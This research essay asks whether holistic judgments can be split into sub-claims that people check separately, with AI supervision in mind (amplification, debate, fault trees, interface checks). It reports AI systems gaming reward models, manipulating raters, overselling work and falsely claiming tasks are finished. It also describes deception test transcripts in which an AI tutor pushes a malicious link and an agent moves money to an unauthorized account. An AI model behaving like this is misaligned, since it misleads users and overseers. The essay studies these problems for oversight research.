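# Can holistic judgments be split into pieces that people check separately?

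## Why judgments are split into pieces, and what a split must achieve

A holistic judgment is a verdict that someone reaches by weighing many considerations together, with no agreed procedure for deriving the verdict from them. A foundation makes one when it decides which research to fund, and an engineer makes one when trading weight against cost and reliability. Splitting such a judgment, also called decomposing it, means replacing the one question with several sub-claims that people can judge one at a time, then working out the answer from their verdicts. Committees have long done something similar with scoring sheets and checklists. Since about 2018, AI safety researchers have studied splitting because, if people could check the pieces, they might be able to supervise AI systems on questions that no person can judge whole.

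### Training on human approval

Training an AI system requires a signal that separates better output from worse. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. But for tasks such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, a single person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge another's attempt. Developers could wait several years and look at economic growth, but a system would learn very slowly from such feedback.

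When people can judge an AI system's outputs, developers usually train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the AI system until its outputs get high scores from the reward model, so the training maximizes approval.

When a judge cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, approval is not a reliable sign of quality. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment reposted by Willison (2024) that training on human approval optimizes "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans", and that a model soon learns to game the reward model. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with benefit to society. A system that maximizes it hard enough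 may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Human experts pose a milder version of the problem. Andreas Stuhlmüller, of the non-profit research group Ought, describes a funder who pays a university to find the best way to treat cancer. The researchers care about that too, but they also care about looking impressive, which helps with papers and citations.

Training can make this worse over time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when developers train against human reviewers, the remaining errors are concentrated among those the reviewers are least likely to catch. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), says AI systems already oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger tasks that a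 program cannot easily check. Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but worry that this may not hold for harder tasks.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 416 raters judged 3,957 items from safety-related work. Committees of three raters got 62.5% right, and the AI model got 65.3%. Shi and colleagues deliberately picked data sets on which models do badly, so these figures aren't typical, but these are the items where a human check would be worth having. Raters who had AI help caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. On items that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for committees that saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. The study doesn't establish that the help caused this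 difference.

### What checkable work leaves out

In 2024 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, distinguished between crisp and fuzzy tasks, a distinction that Bowkis and colleagues take up. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can recognize a picture of a bus, even though hardly anyone could specify what makes it one. Supervision becomes hard when human judgment on a fuzzy task is systematically flawed, because approval then no longer indicates that the work is correct.

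*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, offers a test of whether a task is crisp. Two experts read the problem description and each write a program to check solutions. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one program also passes the other. The guide tells task writers to reject anything with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". Much ordinary work fails the test. METR (2025), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, cites the quality of software documentation as a goal that is hard to score automatically.

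The distinction between easy and hard to verify tasks is rough. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* (2026) compares it to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, because tasks can be hard to verify for quite different reasons. A task that takes a lot of resources to check poses a different problem from one where nobody knows what a check would look like.

One response is to concentrate on work that people can check. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his group's research on supervision focused on them for much of 2025. He proposes automating alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) largely in areas where researchers can already measure progress. In other areas, models could try many things, and someone could then filter the findings and have the interesting ones replicated. Carlsmith (2025),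 in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also wants to start with the research that people can evaluate best and use it to help automate the conceptual research safely.

This is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out the decisions that direct the rest of the work. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research, and dividing resources among its directions, as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Strategic assessment is similar, and so are design trade-offs like those in the transit system, where improving one thing worsens another and no formula determines how much of one to give up for the other. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Leike notes that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on research. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is deciding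 which directions matter and turning vague concerns into precise questions, because AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution. Both could be right, because a choice that takes an afternoon can commit a team for a year.

### Factored cognition

Splitting is the proposed way to let people check these judgments again. Its modern form comes from Paul Christiano's work on training methods and from factored cognition, a project that Stuhlmüller and his colleagues at Ought presented in 2018. The project's central question is whether people can solve hard problems by combining many small contributions from individuals who do not know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer questions, and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes of subjective time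 but replies immediately. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, the second layer holds 10,000 workers and a third would hold a million, none of whom has thought about anything for more than 15 minutes. The question is which problems they still could not solve. Ought later tested the idea with human participants.

Splitting judgments is attractive for supervision because people can look at the steps. In a later primer, Ought contrasts systems that developers supervise by their final results with systems that break tasks into parts people can understand, where each step of the reasoning is supervised.

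Christiano and colleagues' proposal, iterated amplification, turns the thought experiment into a training method. To answer a question, a human expert, H, asks copies of the current AI system, X, a series of subquestions and combines their answers. H with these assistants does somewhat better than X alone, so the developers train X to predict what the combination would answer, give H copies of the improved X, and repeat. If all goes well, X comes to approximate a very large team of copies of H. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the subanswers, which Christiano and colleagues say usually involves value judgments as well as facts. They tried the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and X learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the true answers. In these trials, though, a hand-written program took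 H's place and did the splitting. Christiano and colleagues expressly left open whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

Debate needs far fewer checks. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems give rival answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In their example about choosing a holiday, one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can focus on the passport without comparing the two destinations overall. The full case for either answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read, but the debaters follow a single branch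 down to a statement that the judge can settle. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter, and later work found long false arguments whose flaw neither side could locate. Complexity theory offers encouraging support, though only by analogy. With perfect play, a judge who can do only quick computations could decide any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, problems solvable with modest memory but perhaps enormous time). Without an opponent to expose flaws, the same judge could decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

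### The scheme and its three conditions

Both methods use the same basic form of split. Given a question Q, someone proposes sub-claims c₁, …, cₙ. A checker, either a person or an AI system standing in for one, gives a verdict vᵢ on each cᵢ. The verdict may be true or false, a grade, or a probability. A recombination rule R then turns the verdicts into an answer, R(v₁, …, vₙ). Anyone who finds a sub-claim too hard to judge can split it again, which produces a claim tree whose leaves are the sub-claims that someone checks directly. In amplification, every subquestion that H asks gets an answer, but in debate the judge may check only one leaf, so the method relies on the opponent being ready to challenge false claims in the others.

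For the answer to be trustworthy, three things must hold.

1. The sub-claims together settle Q. If two situations agree on every sub-claim, they also agree on Q.
2. A competent checker can judge each sub-claim with the context she has. Context means information outside the sub-claim that would change her verdict on it.
3. The recombination rule is sound: correct verdicts always lead it to the correct answer.

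The first and third conditions are easy to confuse. The first guarantees that some correct rule exists, while the third requires the rule in use to be correct.

Shi and colleagues tested a method close to the scheme above and got a discouraging result on the second condition. Google's Gemini divided each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater. Committee accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% over all items, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong when working alone. On one data set, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Splitting a judgment does little for supervision if the checker's verdict depends on the system she is supposed to check.

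The third condition is itself a claim that, given these verdicts, this is the answer to Q. Someone has to check that claim, and she cannot do so by looking at only one piece. She could split it too, but the new split would need its own recombination rule, so at some point a person has to accept that the verdicts together establish the answer. In amplification, H does this at every step. Debate makes this step easy by treating a claim as a deductive argument, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues object that the evidence behind a holistic judgment mostly consists of interdependent probabilities, which existing methods cannot combine well.

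Bowkis and colleagues say a split helps as long as people can judge each piece more reliably than the whole, so the pieces can still be hard. They regard how often this holds in alignment research as an open question. The same standard ought to apply to the recombination claim. If judging whether the pieces add up to an answer is as hard as judging the answer directly, the split has only moved the difficulty to the recombination step.

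### Two programmes and one budget

Suppose that a small safety team can pay for one research programme next year. Programme A would build monitors, AI systems that read the logs of another system's work and flag misconduct. Programme B would look for signs of deception in a model's internal computations. Q is whether to fund A rather than B. The team might write down this claim tree, marking each sub-claim crisp if two experts would devise equivalent checks for it:

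| No. | Sub-claim | Rests on | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either programme would fit within the year's budget | leaf | crisp |
| 2 | A is more likely than B to reach its goal within the year | 2.1, 2.2 | fuzzy |
| 2.1 | A's pilot monitor caught at least 80% of the planted violations in its test | leaf | crisp |
| 2.2 | B's main earlier result failed to appear in a second model | leaf | crisp |
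| 3 | Reaching A's goal would be worth at least as much as reaching B's | 3.1, 3.2 | fuzzy |
| 3.1 | No other group has announced a funded project to build such monitors | leaf | crisp |
| 3.2 | Monitors for today's models would still work on the models of two years from now | leaf | fuzzy |
| 4 | The team could take up B a year later at little loss | leaf | fuzzy |

The rule at the top is to fund A if sub-claims 1 to 4 all hold, and simple algebra supports it. If p is a programme's chance of reaching its goal and w > 0 is the value of reaching it, then sub-claim 2 gives p(A) > p(B) and sub-claim 3 gives w(A) ≥ w(B), so p(A)·w(A) > p(B)·w(B). This argument is sound provided a programme that misses its goal is worth nothing and sub-claim 4 covers whatever the one-year comparison leaves out.

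Suppose sub-claim 3 is false and the others are true, and that A has a 60% chance of success and B has a 30% chance. If B's goal is worth three times as much as A's, B has the higher expected value, 0.9 to A's 0.6. If B's goal is worth only one and a half times as much, A has the higher expected value, 0.6 to B's 0.45. All eight sub-claims could get the same verdicts in both cases even though the right decision differs, so the first condition fails. The team then has to ask how much more B's goal is worth, which is a fuzzier question than the one it started with.

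Sub-claim 2.1 shows how the second condition can fail even for a crisp leaf. A checker who sees only the test score will accept it as evidence for A, but she might reconsider if she knew that the team had planted clumsy violations.

The third condition is also hard to meet lower in the tree. Two experts can agree that the pilot monitor passed its test and that B's result did not reappear, yet put the chance that sub-claim 2 is true at 55% and 80%. No formula derives 2 from 2.1 and 2.2, so someone has to judge how much can be inferred from a pilot test about a year's work. Bowkis and colleagues use nearly the same question as their example of a piece that stays fuzzy after the split: how relevant one experiment is to a verdict on a future system.

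## Choosing the pieces: omissions, lost questions and parts that interact

Someone has to write the list of sub-claims before anyone can check them, and a flawed list can lead to a wrong answer even if every check is done perfectly. The safety team choosing between two programmes wrote eight sub-claims, and however carefully it checks them, it will learn nothing about a ninth that nobody thought of. A list can also include many relevant sub-claims without raising the question the team wanted answered. Or it can consist of true statements about separate parts that give the wrong idea of what happens when the parts interact.

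### Missing branches

Engineers assessing a complicated system's safety often draw a fault tree. They put the event they fear at the top, the main ways it could happen below it, and the causes of each below that. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, show one for radioactive waste buried in a salt deposit. Groundwater could carry the waste out, or a large meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcanic eruption could release it directly. Slovic and colleagues point out that someone has to use "educated intuition" to decide which branches to draw and how much each matters, even though the resulting analysis looks objective.

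The same three psychologists had already tested whether people notice when branches are missing. In *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), they used the example of a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some college students saw this tree, and others saw one of two shorter versions, each missing three of the named branches. All the students got a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for.

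A student who noticed that branches were missing should have moved their share to "all other problems". Students with the full tree gave that category 7.8% and the starting system, ignition and mischief a combined 39%. Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other". They put 14% there and spread most of the rest over the branches they could see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

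| Group | People | Share given to "other" | Share that would match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and other engine problems | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

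The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because with the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with about 16% for the students. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study also suggests that expertise reduces the bias without removing it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches, though they still did not adjust fully.

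In a follow-up experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a starting failure was less likely overall than people who saw the full tree. If the same thing happens with a list of risks, a shorter list will make a plan look safer, even to a reader who judges every listed risk correctly. They also found that a branch seemed more important when it was shown as two separate branches. So the person who draws the tree can change how much weight a consideration gets without adding information or saying anything false.

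Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations for why people miss so much. People may judge how common a cause is by how easily it comes to mind (availability), and a branch on the page comes to mind easily. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so file a missing cause under one they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have made it complete. Russo and Kolzow identified availability as a broad threat to such estimates, with ambiguity about the categories adding to it. If they are right, warning a checker that her list may be incomplete, as the students were warned, probably won't help much, because the warning doesn't bring the missing item to mind.

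Nobody had asked them to look for gaps, though, and people whose job is to find missing branches might do better. Debate gives that job to the opposing system, which gains by naming whatever the other side left out. This works only if the opponent knows of the missing consideration, but the judge doesn't have to think of it herself. Most people who forget the starting system would agree that it belongs on the tree once someone mentioned it.

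An easier remedy is to have two people write their lists separately and compare them. Suppose each lists ten considerations and five appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's items, so she presumably found about half of all the considerations. Her ten items therefore suggest a total of about 20 (10 × 10 / 5). The two lists together contain 15, so about five are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the same kind of overlap. The estimate assumes that the two people search independently and that every consideration is equally easy to think of. Availability makes the second assumption doubtful. If both people think of the same obvious items and miss the same obscure ones, their lists overlap a lot and the estimate is too low. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that little is missing, though a small one is still a good reason to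 keep looking.

### When no piece asks the question

A fault tree that leaves something out is still about the right event, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports lists of subtasks that were about something else entirely.

They started with 1,886 items from nine sources and selected 191 on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence. They used 69 of these to set up their methods for choosing between human and AI answers, and reported results on the other 122. One condition, which they call subtask delegation, resembles the method Shi and colleagues tried with Gemini. GPT-5-mini broke each item into subtasks, answered each one and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. A human rater had to answer every subtask where that confidence was below 0.8, and could override the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask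 answers into a final answer. The raters were lay people recruited online, who could search the internet.

Across 195 items, including some from pilot rounds, GPT-5-mini produced an average of 8.86 subtasks per item and passed 1.77 of them to a rater. The table compares the final answers on the 122 test items with the majority verdict of raters working without help and with the answers GPT-5-mini gave on its own.

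| Source of the items | Items | Correct: raters alone | Correct: GPT-5-mini alone | Correct: subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
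| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Delegation scored higher than unaided raters by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search (a difference of two items), 25 on QuALITY (four items) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two items).

The gain on FACTS Search fits the theory best. Questions answered correctly with delegation, such as which politician joined a certain council in the same year as two other events, tended to require several separate facts. A rater can look up each fact without knowing the others. GPT-5-mini also often had low confidence on these facts, and passed 48.6% of its subtasks to people.

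On QuALITY it passed only 0.5% on to people, so they had almost nothing to do. GPT-5-mini got the same number right without any split, so the simplest explanation is that it reads long stories better than a hurried rater does. The result is therefore little evidence about whether people judge better in pieces, although Xu and colleagues credit the split with focusing attention on the relevant passages. The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam concerned a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the permeability of textiles. Xu and colleagues think smaller questions gave the raters somewhere to start searching.

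On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the score fell by 41.7 points. The one correct answer was to an organic chemistry problem in which the reagents act one after another, so the steps could serve as the subtasks. The 11 problems answered incorrectly required satisfying several constraints together, for example in reading a molecule's spectrum or working out its symmetry. On some of these failures, GPT-5-mini's reported confidence was at least 0.9 for every subtask, and it sent the rater no questions.

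It is unclear how much of this loss comes from splitting, because the raters lacked the expertise for either the pieces or the whole. The unaided raters' score may also be inflated, because the correct answer to every GPQA question was the first option on the screen. Raters picked the first option 38.2% of the time on these questions and 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions. GPT-5-mini alone is probably the fairer comparison, and delegation also did worse than that, by three items out of 12.

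The most striking failure was on deception, where raters read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and answered yes or no to whether its behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked with a user about gardening while secretly trying to get them to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this item into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent moved money to an unauthorized account. GPT-5-mini wrote 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and passed none to the rater. In a third, from Web of Lies, GPT-5-mini checked the false claim the assistant promoted but included no subtask directly on whether the assistant was being deceptive.

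Delegation got none of the 17 deception items right, while unaided raters got nine and GPT-5-mini alone got 14. The paper's introduction gives the effect as "+0pp", which misleadingly reads as if delegation had made no difference. Random guessing would get eight or nine right on average. A score of zero suggests that the last step often didn't answer the yes-or-no question at all, which would make sense if it had only advice about weeds to work with.

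These 17 items also account for the poor overall result. On the other 105, delegation got 36 right, unaided raters 34 and GPT-5-mini 32, so the overall figures are not evidence that splitting hurts in general. A lead of two items is also far too small to show that splitting helps.

The gardening list fails the condition that the sub-claims together settle the question. If an honest tutor gave the same gardening advice without the link, all ten subtasks would get the same answers, but the right verdict would change from suspicious to innocent. Anyone can test a list this way before paying people to check it, by trying to describe a situation in which every sub-claim keeps its verdict but the answer to the original question changes. If that is easy, the list needs another item. The test catches a lost question quickly but is less good at catching omissions, because imagining such a situation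 takes the same knowledge that the list's author lacked.

Xu and colleagues suggest having a program first classify the kind of question an item poses, then using instructions suited to that kind. For deception, these would call for subtasks about whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. Another suggestion is to show the rater the whole conversation, with suspicious passages highlighted, and ask about each section in turn. Either might well work on these transcripts, where the researchers knew that the question was about deception, but an overseer in ordinary use may not know this. If a user asks whether some gardening advice is sound, ten subtasks about gardening are appropriate, and nothing in the request would lead anyone to add one about the link.

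The logic puzzles in BIG-Bench failed in a quieter way. For some of them GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into formal logic, with a stated confidence of 1.00, and left the solving of the puzzle off the list. Suppose that Ann says Ben is lying, Ben says Carl is lying, and Carl says Ann and Ben are both lying. Write a, b and c for "Ann, Ben or Carl is telling the truth". The translations are

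a ↔ ¬b, b ↔ ¬c, c ↔ (¬a ∧ ¬b).

A checker can confirm each of them in seconds and still not know who is lying. To find out, someone has to try the possibilities. If Ann is truthful, then Ben is lying, so Carl is truthful, so Ann is lying, which is a contradiction. So Ann is lying, Ben is truthful and Carl is lying. Solving the puzzle consists entirely of this reasoning, which Xu and colleagues' experiment left to the recombination step, where no rater saw it.

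They recommend that every split include the step that determines the final answer. This is easy for a logic puzzle, because someone can write down the solution and a program can check it. For a funding decision, that step is the recombination claim, and listing it doesn't make it easier to judge.

### Parts that interact

Suppose a company's laptop scores 10 on an overall measure of quality. Its engineers propose a faster processor and a thinner case without a fan. A checker tests each change separately on the old laptop and confirms that each change alone raises the score to 12. The company makes both changes, the laptop overheats, and the score drops to 5.

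| | Old case | Thin case |
|---|---|---|
| Old processor | 10 | 12 |
| Fast processor | 12 | 5 |

Both checkers were right. If the two gains added up, the new laptop would score 10 + 2 + 2 = 14. The interaction between the changes is the difference between the real score and that sum, 5 − 14 = −9. The sub-claim "the thin case improves the laptop" omits the condition that everything else stays the same. The case adds 2 points with the old processor but takes away 7 with the fast one. A laptop that scored 14 with both changes would have passed the same two checks, so the checks don't settle whether to make both changes.

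Testing one change at a time, each on the latest version, prevents this accident. The engineers put in the fast processor, try the thin case on the new laptop, see the score drop from 12 to 5 and keep the old case. But this procedure can miss good combinations. If two changes each reduce the score to 8 but together raise it to 15, engineers who test them one at a time will reject both. For example, changing only a plug or only its socket leaves an appliance that nobody can connect, even if changing both would be an improvement.

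The number of checks grows quickly when people check combinations of parts as well as single parts. Twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At an hour per check, the single parts take half a working week, while the pairs and triples take about 33 weeks. Checking every pair can also miss problems that appear only when three parts are combined. For example, if a circuit breaker trips at 13 amps, any two of three 5-amp heaters can share the circuit because they draw only 10 amps, but all three together draw 15 amps and trip the breaker.

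An electrician would add up the amps rather than test 1,140 groups of heaters. The heaters affect each other only through the total current, so 20 measurements and one sum cover every possible combination. How well a judgment splits depends less on its number of parts than on how they affect each other.

Herbert Simon gave this idea its standard form in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each group affect each other strongly while the groups affect each other only weakly. He gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take much longer to even out. Over a short period, someone can study one room and ignore the others. Over a longer period the other rooms matter, but only through their average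 temperature. Simon's idea suggests splitting a judgment where the connections are weak and giving the person who checks each piece a few summary figures about the rest.

Two years later the architect Christopher Alexander applied similar thinking to design in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*. He represented a design problem as a list of requirements and linked any two where meeting one makes the other easier or harder to meet. Requirements with many links between them belong in one piece, because a designer has to solve them together. Alexander argued that the headings designers normally use, such as economics or acoustics, often cut across these groups. A funding panel that scores importance, difficulty and cost on separate sheets may have the same problem, because a project's difficulty depends a good deal on how much money it gets.

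To use Alexander's method, someone first has to find the links. For 20 requirements, that means judging whether one affects the other in each of 190 pairs, and whoever judges a pair has to understand both requirements. Pairwise links would also miss the interaction among the three heaters. So the person who decides how to split the problem needs to understand the whole of it fairly well, even if the people who check the pieces do not.

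Design trade-offs show why this matters. Suppose the sub-claims about a bridge are that it can weigh under 10 tonnes and that it can carry 50. An engineer proves the first with a sketch of a light bridge and the second with a sketch of a strong one. Both claims are true, and there may still be no bridge that meets both requirements. In logical notation, where L(x) means that design x is light enough and S(x) that it is strong enough,

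∃x L(x) and ∃x S(x) do not imply ∃x (L(x) ∧ S(x)).

This problem arises because both requirements depend on the thickness of the steel. It goes away once every sub-claim refers to the same finished design, as in "this bridge weighs 9 tonnes" and "this bridge carries 52 tonnes". Splitting is therefore much safer for checking an existing design than for producing one. Even then, separate checks don't determine which bridge to build if one is lighter, another is stronger, and both meet the minimum requirements.

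A checker can deal with an interaction between parts once someone has listed it as something to check. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model turns a user's instructions into rules, extracts simple facts from the record of what another AI system did, and passes both to a program that checks the logic. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if she flies, the hotel must start on the day she arrives. The AI system books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget, but the dates break the second rule, so the program rejects the trip. Each booking looks fine on its own, and the system catches the clash because the user stated the rule that connects them.

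Even in this small example, the formal rule leaves out part of the request. The user asked for a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival. Zhou and colleagues' rule requires only that check-in be no earlier than arrival, so a hotel booked from 20 March would pass. The program proves only that the bookings satisfy the rule it received, so someone still has to judge whether that rule is what the user meant. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over methods in which an AI model judges the record directly. They measured accuracy by agreement with a majority vote of three leading AI models, so we don't know how often people would have agreed.

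### What interfaces and integration tests require

Engineers could reply that aircraft and computers have enormous numbers of interacting parts, yet are built by separate teams and mostly work. Engineers manage the interactions with interfaces, which are agreements about what passes between parts, and with integration tests, which test the parts together.

An interface can turn the laptop problem into two checks that can be done separately. Suppose the old processor gives off 15 watts of heat and the fast one 25, while the old case can remove 30 watts and the thin one 18. The laptop stays cool if the case can remove at least as much heat as the processor produces. The engineers fix a limit of h watts. One team checks that the processor's heat p is at most h, and the other checks that the case's capacity c is at least h. Neither team needs to know anything about the other's part. If both checks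 succeed, then p ≤ h ≤ c, so the laptop stays cool.

The result now depends on h. If h is 25 watts, the fast processor and the old case pass, for a score of 12. If h is 18, the old processor and the thin case pass, also for a score of 12. But if h is 20, which looks like a natural compromise, both new parts fail and the company keeps the old laptop, which scores 10. The separate checks are sound at all three values, but a poor choice of h rules out both improvements, so someone who understands the whole laptop has to choose it.

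The interface must also cover every way the parts affect each other. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, which failed on several early flights because its designers hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. A team could have checked the cargo compartment and the controls separately against the agreed interface without finding the problem. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the designers meant the five emergency cooling systems to be independent, but a single fire damaged them all because their electrical cables ran close together. Details like cable routes rarely seem worth including in an interface. An analyst can make a similar mistake about independence by counting five reports as separate evidence when they share a source.

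Integration tests exist partly to find such surprises. They require that people can assemble and run the whole, tell whether it worked, and tolerate a failure. Software often meets all three conditions, since a company can run its complete program every night and fix any failures the next morning. A dam meets only the first two, because its first real test comes when the reservoir fills. About one new dam in 300 fails at that point, according to Slovic and colleagues. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, after its engineers had felt certain they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction.

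Holistic judgments often meet none of them. A strategic assessment has no prototype, and nobody can run the next ten years twice to compare two policies. A research programme takes years to produce results, and experts may then disagree about whether it succeeded.

Some of the engineers' methods still carry over. A foundation can give two programmes separate staff and budgets, which stops them from competing for the same people but reduces flexibility. It can fund both for three months and see whether they interfere with each other. It can also ask a reviewer to judge programme B twice, first assuming that A goes ahead and then assuming that it doesn't. This adds only one question when there are two programmes, but with 20, each programme has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible combinations of the others to take into account, so someone must pick the few that matter. The foundation may know, for example,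 that good monitors would make a second method of catching deception less valuable, and ask about that pair. A reviewer who sees only the file on programme B would have no reason to raise the interaction.

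## What a checker misses when shown only one piece

A checker can weigh the evidence in front of her correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, because something she never saw would have changed her mind. Researchers at Ought ran into this repeatedly and described it with conditional probabilities. Let S be a claim about a text, q a short quotation from the text and t the full text. Then it can happen that

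P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

Both figures can be right. P(S | q) is the chance that S holds for a text when the checker knows only that the text contains q. If S holds for 65% of such texts, then 0.65 is the correct estimate for someone who has seen only q, and accepting S will be a mistake 35% of the time.

Converting the probabilities to odds shows how much she is missing. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of S, and 0.1 means odds of 9 to 1 against. To move her from 0.6 to 0.1, the rest of the text must be 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 times as likely if S is false as if S is true. So she has seen only a fairly weak piece of evidence for S and is missing strong evidence against it.

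The estimate also assumes that nobody picked q because it seems to support S. Suppose a review has 50 sentences, and each independently has a 5% chance of seeming to support a particular false claim. Someone looking for a sentence to quote in support of that claim then has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of finding one.

### Film reviews judged one step at a time

In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment on whether people can tell true claims from false ones when each person sees only one step of the argument. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true or at least 90% confident was false. The same expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even if it was false, and a different expert picked quotations from the review to rebut each step.

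Each tree had three versions, and no judge saw the review. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth 2, the expert supported the main claim with sub-claims and each sub-claim with quotations. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all its sub-claims were true, while others estimated how likely one sub-claim was given its quotations.

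At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile, such as the 25th, and accepted the step if the result was above a threshold. If any step failed, the whole tree failed, and Ought counted the main claim as judged false.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. At depth 0, the median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so people couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge.

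Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. Recall is the share of true claims that the judges accept, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are true.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
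| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth. Three other settings at depth 2 gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, and calling every claim false would have scored 51%. The results for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, compared with 49 for depth 2, so the columns cover slightly different sets of trees. With so few trees, the gap between depths 1 and 2 could easily be due to chance, and Ought doesn't claim that it is real.

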